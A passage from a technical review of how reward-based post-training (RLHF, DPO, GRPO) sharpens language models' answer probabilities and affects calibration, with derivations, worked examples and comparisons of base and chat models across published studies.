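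Real training lies between these cases. It teaches the model some distinctions, which raises accuracy, and it makes the model's answer probabilities more extreme where it has learned none. The model becomes overconfident when its confidence rises faster than its accuracy on new questions.

### Several answers, and what remains recoverable

With more than two answers, the tilt takes probability from the less likely ones and concentrates it at the top.

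| Answer | Base model | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The order of the four answers never changes. For questions with two answers, the formula also preserves the order across questions, because logit p and (2p − 1)/β both increase with p, and so q does too. Anyone who knew β could therefore compute p from q. The ECE would rise while AUROC stayed the same. The information disappears from the output only at β = 0, where every answer above 50% goes to 100%.

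In practice, the base probability becomes hard to estimate from samples before then. At β = 0.1, base probabilities of 80% and 90% both rise above 99.9%, so a researcher who drew 50 responses to either kind of question would usually get the same answer every time.

Reward maximisation can lower AUROC when questions have different numbers of plausible answers. Suppose that on one question the base model splits its probability evenly between two answers. On another it gives 45% to one answer and 5% to each of eleven others. At β = 1/3, confidence in the top answer stays at 50% on the first question and rises to 73% on the second, so the policy is now more confident on the question it is less likely to get right. The top probability alone is no longer enough to recover the base model's confidence. The full list of probabilities still is, because only one value of the normalising constant makes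 the recovered pᵢ sum to one. A fall in AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost information.

Because log loss is strictly proper, tilting a calibrated base model also raises its log loss. For the 70% questions, the loss rises from 0.611 to 0.627 at β = 1, 0.736 at β = 1/3 and 1.462 at β = 0.1. At β = 1/3, the loss is already higher than the 0.693 of a constant 50% forecast.

The tilt is certain to increase log loss only if it uses no information beyond what the base model had already learned. A reward also carries information about which answers are right, so the policy's log loss can fall if it learns a new distinction from the reward.

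### Reverse KL is not the cause

Many papers attribute the loss of diversity after reward training to the direction of a KL divergence. As derived earlier, maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₁), which puts the policy first and the target second. Forward KL puts the target first. Reverse KL is usually described as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of the target, while forward KL is described as covering all the peaks.

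Researchers have used mode-seeking to explain opposite outcomes. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), RLVR methods minimise reverse KL and are therefore prone to concentrating on a single solution. Lambert also calls mode-seeking a structural property of reverse KL, but uses it to explain why reinforcement learning preserves the breadth of a model's earlier knowledge.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the description fits only restricted models. A single bell curve, for example, cannot match a target with two peaks, so the direction of the KL divergence determines which approximation is best. Reverse KL picks one peak, while forward KL stretches the curve across both. A flexible model can match the target exactly. Both divergences are then zero at the same distribution, which has two peaks if the target does.

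Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a result of this kind for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. When the target keeps a certain share of the old behaviour, minimising reverse KL recovers that share. Minimising forward KL on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero. The results differ because the second procedure's target contains no old behaviour.

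For a flexible model, then, the shape of the target determines how concentrated the optimum is. GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two responses under it:

log ( π₁(y) / π₁(y′) ) = log ( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β

A small difference in reward can change the probabilities enormously. With β = 0.001, described as a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by more than 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a model will practically never sample a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

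If two responses earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities remain those of the reference model for every positive β. The ratio changed in the worked example, where every correct answer earned 1, because rewards were averaged over many questions and the two answers' averages were 0.7 and 0.3. Different wordings of one answer have equal average rewards if the check ignores wording, so the optimum changes only their total probability, as in the earlier Canberra example.

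Reversing the divergence in the penalty would not prevent the sharpening either. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the penalty KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the 70% questions, their formula gives 77% at β = 1, 85% at β = 1/3 and 94% at β = 0.1. These values are somewhat lower than the 78%, 89% and 99% with the original penalty, but still above 70%. The preprint played down the type of penalty, but the ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* names it as one of four things that jointly set the target, along with the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty.

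Actual training may not reach the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that gradient ascent takes when there is no penalty. The policy has one adjustable logit per outcome, and a(i) is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. They show that

d/dt log ( π(i) / π(j) ) = π(i) · a(i) − π(j) · a(j)

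Two correct outcomes have the same a, so the more probable one receives the larger update and the gap between them grows. For example, if two correct answers start at 40% and 30% and a wrong one at 30%, following the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1% leaves the correct ones at about 71% and 28%. Their ratio grows from 1.3 to 2.6, although every split between them would earn the same reward. The change slows as the wrong answer disappears, because a approaches zero.

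Sinha and colleagues' theorem concerns expected reward alone. Adding a KL penalty changes both the objective and its optimum, so their claim that the collapse is unavoidable whatever the KL regularisation is too strong.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the path training takes can affect the result even with a penalty. They asked a three-billion-parameter model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model preferred. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, which would have kept the preference for 1. When the researchers kept the same kind of penalty but adjusted the rewards so that the target gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced both about equally often.

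### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has the same optimum by construction. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π₁ to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log ( π₁(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

The DPO derivation combines this expression for the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a judge prefers y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels, leaving the DPO loss. If preferences follow this model and the data are sufficient, minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the reward implied by those preferences.

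The loss is a proper scoring rule for forecasts of which response judges prefer. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. At the optimum, the implied forecast is also 70%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.847. Dividing this difference by β gives the log of the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B. If these are the only possible responses, the policy produces A 70% of the time at β = 1, 93% at β = 1/3 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. When β is small, the policy can therefore give responses extreme probabilities even though its implied forecast of preferences is calibrated.

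As with RLHF, judges may not prefer the correct answer. If they prefer a confident wrong one, both methods will make it more probable, so the model's confidence can rise while its accuracy falls.

### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

The linearity argument concerns the probabilities of responses, but a response can itself be a probability. Suppose the model has to state how likely it is that a certain answer is correct, and the reward for stating c is

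−(c − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and it is strictly proper. If the answer is correct 70% of the time, stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, stating 90% earns −0.25 and stating 100% earns −0.30. Expected reward is still linear in the policy, and without a penalty the optimum still puts all its probability on one response. That response is "70%".

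A model that chooses both the answer and the stated confidence could exploit this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding the usual reward for correctness:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

For an answer that is correct with probability p, the best stated confidence is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on rewards for abstaining, derives the same formula by averaging the reward over user risk thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. It assumes that the model withholds an answer whenever its stated confidence is below the user's threshold.

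Adding a proper scoring rule to the correctness reward does not always preserve the incentive to be correct. Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier term with log loss removes this incentive. With log loss, an answer that is right half the time, reported with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, whereas a certainly wrong answer reported with 0% confidence has a reward of zero. The wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward whenever the best available answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. A bounded proper score avoids this if the correctness reward has enough weight.

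*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives more general conditions. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting is the unique optimum if

f′(c) = (c − 1) · h(c) and g′(c) = c · h(c)

for some function h that is always negative. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is the case h = −2. The honest expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so a model has reason to answer as well as it can only if this difference is never negative. For the Brier version it is 2p. For the log version it is 1 + logit p, which is negative when p is below 27%.

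These rewards calibrate the confidence the model states, but the probabilities with which it chooses answers can remain extreme. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a 2026 paper on RLVR, proves that under a strictly proper score the best stated confidence for a question equals the policy's own expected rate of correct answers. In the worked example at β = 1/3, this would be 65% before the policy chose an answer. If it stated its confidence after answering, the calibrated figures would be 70% for A and 30% for B. The policy would still answer A 89% of the time, so its sampled confidence would be miscalibrated even though its verbalized confidence was calibrated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to responses that list several answers, each with its own stated probability.

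Reinforcement learning can also calibrate the answer probabilities themselves, but only if the reward depends on them. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes sampling an option from the model and giving a reward of 1 minus the option's probability if it is right, and 0 minus that probability if it is wrong. A correct answer with a probability of 30% gets a reward of 0.7, while one with a probability of 99% gets only 0.01. The average update is half the gradient of the Brier score, so the probabilities stop changing on average when each equals how often that option is right.

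Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes probabilities proportional to reward. Their goal is diversity rather than calibration, but if the average reward of each answer is pᵢ, as in the worked example, these probabilities are exactly the calibrated ones.

### When reward maximisation undermines calibration

Whether reward maximisation undermines calibration therefore depends on the reward. It undermines calibration if the reward depends on which answer the model gives but not on the probability the model assigned to it, the base model is calibrated, and training cannot teach the policy to separate questions that look alike. Under these conditions, for every positive β, the optimal policy gives the most likely answer a higher probability than the frequency with which it is correct, except in ties or when the answer was already certain.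 A smaller β makes the excess larger.

The second condition matters because training on the reward raises the probability of the better answer even if that probability is already calibrated. If a base model gave only 50% to an answer that was right 90% of the time, training with β = 1/3 would raise the probability to 92%, greatly improving calibration. If the base model already gave that answer 90%, the same training would raise the probability to 99%, making the model overconfident.

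The claim also covers only the probabilities with which a model gives its answers. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on any confidence the model states alongside them. If stated confidence becomes inflated after such training, something else must be the cause, such as raters who prefer a confident tone or changes that spread from one kind of response to another.

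## Comparisons of released base and chat models

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and a chat model, which is the base model after post-training. Giving both the same questions is a simple way to test the theory. If the base model is close to calibrated and reward training has sharpened its probabilities over answers, the chat model should be overconfident.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

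OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, each with four options labeled A to D. They grouped the probabilities the model gave to each letter into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The pre-trained model's points followed the diagonal closely. According to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

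ECE over all four options, as in this figure, is usually lower than ECE for the top answer alone, because every question adds three less likely options with smaller errors. In the earlier four-answer example with β = 1/3, the top answer's probability is 12 points too high, but the average error over the four answers is 6 points.

Loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried. GPT-4 was also much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this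 contrast can't be attributed to either.

OpenAI withheld most of the information needed to explain the figure. The report names RLHF but gives no further details of the training method, and it omits the model's size, the training compute and how the datasets were built. The caption doesn't identify the questions in the subset or the prompts each version received. The figure therefore shows that calibration got worse over post-training as a whole, but it doesn't show that the reward caused the decline.

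### Why the errors sit at high confidence

The shape of this figure is one objection to explaining it by sharpening. The post-trained model is miscalibrated mainly where its confidence is between 60% and 90%, and much less so between 10% and 40%. If training moves probability from unlikely answers to the most likely one, it should distort low probabilities too.

The objection is sound for questions with only two plausible answers. The two probabilities sum to one, so if a confidence of 89% is 19 points too high, the matching 11% is 19 points too low. The ranges 10–40% and 60–90% mirror each other, so sharpening should distort them equally.

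With four plausible answers, the top answer gains probability from three others, so each of them loses less. At β = 0.1 in the four-answer example, the top answer has a probability of 74% but is right 40% of the time, so its probability is 34 points too high. The second has a probability of 20% and is right 30% of the time, so its probability is 10 points too low. The last two fall below 10%, which puts them outside the disputed range.

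Mixing different questions reduces the visible error further. Suppose that half the questions are like that example, and that on the other half a calibrated base model gives 28% to one option and 24% to each of the others. At β = 0.1, these probabilities become 37% and 21%. The 10–40% range now contains some options that are 9 points too high and others that are 3 or 10 points too low. Their average confidence is 24% and their accuracy is 26%, so the errors almost cancel. The 60–90% range contains only top answers, all overconfident.

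Sharpening can therefore produce the asymmetry, but only if enough questions have more than two plausible options. Checking this would require the probabilities for individual questions, which OpenAI did not publish. The example also implies that options assigned a probability below 10% should be right more often than predicted.

### Newer open models on the same benchmark

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of open base and chat models on MMLU. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, which marks the user's text and the model's replies, they tested each chat model both with the base model's plain prompt and with the template. The last column below is the chat model's share of wrong answers with the template.

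| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat model with plain prompt | ECE, chat model with template | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

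ECE was higher in the chat model than in the base model in all six pairs. On average, it rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the same prompt and to 0.220 with the chat template, so most of the increase does not come from the template. For the two Llama models, however, the template accounts for about half of the increase.

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps, but the average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232. Since the Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, the chat models' probabilities were worse forecasts overall, even though their top answers were right more often.

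The paper describes its ECE and Brier score as covering all four options, as in OpenAI's figure. But Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is too high to be an average over four options, which could not exceed about 0.36 for a model with 58% accuracy. The values look like scores for the top answer alone, so they shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's figure.

A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. The last column shows that both Gemma chat models are close to this limit, while the Qwen3 models reach 80–90% of it and the Llama models a little over half. Within each family, the larger chat model has a much lower ECE, but mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. In this small sample, how close a chat model comes to total confidence depends more on who trained it than on its size.

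*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning for many measures of uncertainty. The probabilities of multiple-choice options were well calibrated for most models but "actively anti-calibrated" for the instruction-tuned versions of all the Llama 2 and Mistral models. Yet on one of the paper's question sets, every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less by at least one measure, so whether a chat model appears calibrated can depend on the measure used.

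*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) is the clearest exception. Models had to name the intention behind a user's request, and confidence came from the probability of the text they generated. Of eight base and chat pairs, five were worse calibrated after instruction tuning and three were better. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085, which is a large drop, though small differences mean little with only 500 requests.

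The theory allows for such cases because it predicts harm only where the base model was calibrated, and an ECE of 0.220 indicates poor calibration. The prompts contained no solved examples, so they may have given a base model little indication of which labels the researchers wanted, and instruction tuning teaches a model to work that out. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

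### More than 650 evaluations of sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the probability of an answer in free text, rather than the probability of a letter as in multiple-choice tests. They also covered far more models, listing over 60 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

The questions came from four datasets, with up to 10,000 from each: GSM8K (grade-school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models). Every prompt began with five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for math only, a chain of reasoning followed by the answer.

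The researchers measured confidence by sampling, as described earlier. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When the model answered a math question with a phrase or after reasoning, a program extracted the answers and compared them. For all other responses, another language model reduced each one to a short answer, and outside math it also judged which answers had the same meaning. The researchers counted the model as right on a question if the largest group of equivalent answers matched the reference.

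Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces bins with a moving average. They fixed the width of the averaging at 0.05 so that the results would resemble an ordinary ECE with narrow bins. SmoothECE differs from the smooth calibration error (smCE) in the theorems described earlier.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four sets and in both direct styles, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. This is notable for SimpleQA because small models know few of the answers. To be calibrated there, such a model has to give varied answers to most questions instead of repeating one wrong answer 50 times.

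For base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish training details. Earlier studies using multiple-choice questions, including Kadavath et al., had found that larger base models were better calibrated. In the six pairs above, the larger base model has a slightly lower ECE for Llama and Qwen3 but a higher one for Gemma, so these pairs don't resolve the disagreement.

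Among the overconfident chat models, calibration error was lower where accuracy was higher, but only by about as much as the limit set by the error rate would require. This matches the pattern in the MMLU table.

### Reasoning in steps

Base models became underconfident on both math sets when they reasoned in writing before answering, whereas most chat models were overconfident.

The cause is how sampling turns many derivations into one answer. Suppose 30 of 50 derivations reach the correct answer and the other 20 contain errors that lead to various wrong answers. The confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is correct. On GSM8K this happened on nearly every question, so accuracy was close to 100% while confidence was well below it.

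Raising the probability of the most common answer would lower the log loss in such cases, but the model can't easily predict that answer before it starts writing, which is the condition discussed earlier. These models had no reward training, and they were calibrated on the same kinds of questions when they answered immediately, so neither reward training nor the difficulty of math can explain the failure.

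The add-on mentioned earlier, which learns to predict a model's answers from the question alone, gives a more direct test. The researchers trained one on GSM8K for each response style and each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. When an add-on predicted less accurately, the model's calibration tended to be worse. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model only with its own responses.

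In all the chain-of-thought cases, the model predicted its own answers badly and was poorly calibrated, so much of the correlation among the 15 cases comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. That contrast less easily explains why the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the same two problems when it replied in full sentences.

Chat models that reasoned in steps were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Reward training may well improve calibration on problems like those in GSM8K, where a base model's most common answer is right more often than the model gives it. More consistent answers would bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On harder problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, the same consistency would produce overconfidence. The comparison is compatible with this explanation but can't confirm it,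 because nobody tracked the models during training.

### Stated percentages and long texts

Base models can be poorly calibrated when they write their confidence as a percentage. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models to write a percentage for each MMLU option, the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, although the same models' letter probabilities were close to calibrated. The chat models did worse, at 0.41 to 0.71 under the template. Low log loss on ordinary text evidently does not ensure that the percentages a model writes match its accuracy.

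To test long texts, Cao gave base models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. As the texts went on, the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the generated text rose. The growing gap between entropy and log loss described earlier therefore came from the rising entropy.

Making a model ten times larger reduced its error by only about 11% on the two sets of prose, compared with about 50% on code. Cao's explanation is that a model has to give some probability to a great many rare tokens, and when it produces one, the context no longer resembles its training text. The next predictions become more uncertain, which makes another rare token more likely. Rare tokens make up a larger part of prose than of code, so additional training data removes them more slowly.

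Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy but raised their log loss on human text. Lowering the sampling temperature had the same two effects without any training. In some of the largest chat models, entropy fell below log loss, which means they were overconfident by this measure. How the strength of the effect changed with model size differed across model families.

The rise in log loss is expected if post-training concentrates a distribution fitted to human text. But it is weak evidence about factual confidence, because a chat model has also learned a different style, which alone would make a Wikipedia passage or an amateur story less probable.

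### Results for models of 2026

Developers have published very little about the calibration of current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine reports, including those for Gemini 3.5 Flash and for open models such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. They describe OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an exception and say that later releases did not follow its example.

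Outside researchers can fill this gap for open models, but not for most commercial ones, whose developers don't release the base versions. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which develops a way to score the truth of statements from a model's probabilities, used base and instruction-tuned versions of two 2026 model families, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4. The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters, which is too small to represent a frontier system. The strongest evidence on the effect of post-training still comes from models released between 2023 and 2025.

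### What else differs between the two models

Developers usually release only the final result of several post-training stages, so a chat model differs from its base model in more than the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning on confident, one-sided example answers could make a model overconfident even without training on a reward, because log loss would calibrate it to those examples.

Researchers also often prompt base and chat models differently. Nakkiran and colleagues gave chat models explicit formatting instructions and the chat template, whereas base models saw mainly the solved examples. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) extends OpenAI's MMLU analysis to reasoning models, which write a long derivation before the letter whose probability is used as the confidence measure. The derivation has usually reached an answer by then, so a high probability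 for the matching letter may reflect only that the model is consistent with its own text.

In the six model pairs tested on MMLU, calibration still declines from base to chat when both models get the same plain prompt, so prompt format alone doesn't explain the decline. These results don't separate the effects of the different training stages and their data. That requires models that share a starting point and differ in a single stage, such as the base, fine-tuned and DPO versions of Mistral-7B in the Zephyr series.

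## Experiments that change the training objective

If the training objective is what undermines calibration, answer probabilities in the Zephyr series should become much more extreme during DPO than during fine-tuning. But the two stages also use different data, so such a difference could not be attributed to the objective alone. A stricter experiment is to train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the rule for scoring responses.

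### The same questions under log loss and under reward

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each, using 35,000 examples from the training sets of several benchmarks. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

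advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward in this experiment was 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, and the KL coefficient was only 0.001. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

For classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, the researchers divided the probability of the model's chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. For math and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages over seven test sets were as follows.

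| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT produced by far the best calibration, as the account predicts. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. Log loss removed most of the miscalibration, while further reward training left most of it in place. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident, the experiment can't show that reward training harms calibration in a model that starts out calibrated.

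The detailed results for TriviaQA are more informative than the averages. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, and the table shows the results for groups three to seven.

| Group | SFT confidence | SFT accuracy | GRPO confidence | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.8% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 44.0% | 1.1% | 44.4% |
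| 6 | 64.4% | 63.8% | 95.9% | 66.6% |
| 7 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 79.5% |

The training data included self-evaluation questions, for which GRPO gave a reward of 1 if the model's "Yes" or "No" was right. If 44% of the answers in a group are correct, always replying "No" earns 0.56 on average and always replying "Yes" earns 0.44. At 67%, "Yes" earns more. A model that maximises this reward should therefore switch from near-certain "No" to near-certain "Yes" where accuracy passes 50%, and the GRPO model did. The starting model switched much too early, between groups with accuracies of 24% and 34%. Reward training moved the switch to about the right place but did not make it more gradual.

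Of the curves measured in these experiments, this one most closely matches the theory of sharpening. It also shows that reward training can make a model underconfident, since the GRPO model gave almost no probability to answers that were right 44% of the time.

DPO produced a similar switch. Each training pair consisted of the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one, and β was 0.05. If two labels start out equally probable and one is correct on 70% of similar questions, the optimal policy at this β makes that label more than 20 million times as probable as the other.

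SFT had an advantage in this comparison that ordinary SFT lacks. The model trained on labelled questions from the benchmarks used for testing, including right and wrong answers marked "Yes" or "No", so log loss directly scored its confidence in its own answers. The researchers also kept only correct responses when they built the math and trivia data. As explained earlier, this filtering should sharpen the model's distribution over answers, but a test based on "Yes" and "No" would not detect the sharpening.

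Accuracy also depended on which solutions the model was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

### More confident, yet with a lower calibration error

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tracked a model's confidence during GRPO training, which makes it relevant to the claim that RLVR damages calibration. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on math problems for about 120 steps. Average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

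They also reported that overconfidence error, which is like ECE but covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Those values match the averages over five math benchmarks in their main results, where the other measures follow a different pattern.

| Measure of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
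| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

After training, ECE was lower for both measures of confidence, and overconfidence error was higher only for token probability. Accuracy rose by 11 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even as the model grew more certain. The accuracy gain less easily explains the fall in AUROC, which means that both measures became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

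As printed, the formula for overconfidence error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so the result can't exceed ECE. But after GRPO the reported overconfidence error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248, so the researchers must have averaged over the overconfident bins alone. The curve of average confidence is also hard to reconcile with the table. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, the trained model was right 42.5% of the time, so an average confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported value is 0.370. The curve and the table must therefore come from different samples or calculations.

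As in the experiment with Qwen3-4B, the starting model had already been post-trained and was poorly calibrated. Under this account, a correctness reward should make such a model more certain, and it did. Whether ECE then rises or falls depends on how much accuracy improves, which the objective alone doesn't determine. Results on code were also mixed, with ECE falling from 0.482 to 0.393 on one set of programming problems and rising slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083, on an easier set where the model was already right 90% of the time.

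### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compares SFT and GRPO with a third method, on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a stronger model supplies the target probabilities for each token. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method on the same set of math problems. The SFT examples were correct solutions from the stronger model.

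The study's confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token distribution is. The score isn't a probability, so calibration in the sense used here doesn't apply to it. The study tested only how well the score ranks problems and solutions.

Before the model wrote anything, the score's average AUROC for predicting which problems it would solve was 0.594 in the starting model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after GRPO. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, and after GRPO the model's first prediction did tend to be more concentrated on problems it would fail. Someone who knew this could reverse the score and get an AUROC of 0.680, higher than for any of the other models, so the low value doesn't show that training removed the information.

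Once the solutions were complete, the GRPO model had the most useful score. The researchers sampled many solutions per problem and took the most common answer, either among all solutions or among the most confident tenth.

| Training | All solutions | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

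Under distillation, the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in correct ones towards the end, which explains why selecting by confidence hurt. These results show that the same training can make a signal worse before reasoning and better after it, so the outcome of a comparison between training methods can depend on where the researcher measures confidence. They don't directly test the account, because neither log loss nor expected reward implies anything about how well token concentration ranks solutions at a given point.

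### When supervised fine-tuning does the damage

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and that RLHF afterwards left it roughly unchanged. The harm from instruction tuning is unexpected because SFT also minimizes log loss, which should favour calibration.

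One study measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's next-token predictions in three settings: random positions in ordinary text, the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and the answer letters of MMLU questions. Fine-tuning harmed calibration in all three. The harm was greater when the fine-tuning examples came from another language model, and smaller with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

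These details suggest that the fine-tuning data, rather than log loss itself, may explain the worse calibration. Fine-tuning fits the model to its examples, and the examples here were few and unlike the test text. One of the sets, Alpaca, has 52,000 instructions with responses written by a GPT model. Such text is more uniform than human writing, so a model that learns to predict it well will be too certain about human writing. Training that changes fewer weights preserves more of the original distribution. Zhu and colleagues also tracked a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters through pretraining on a very large and varied body of text. Its ECE on ordinary text dropped early and stayed low while accuracy was still improving. This fits the earlier point that a model can be calibrated long before its loss is as low as possible.

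Given this explanation, the account can no longer predict how a stage of training will affect calibration from the loss function alone, because log loss on narrow or one-sided data can damage calibration as much as a reward can. In both studies, log loss pulled the model towards its training text, but SFT improved calibration when Xie and colleagues trained on the tested tasks and worsened it when Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on something else.

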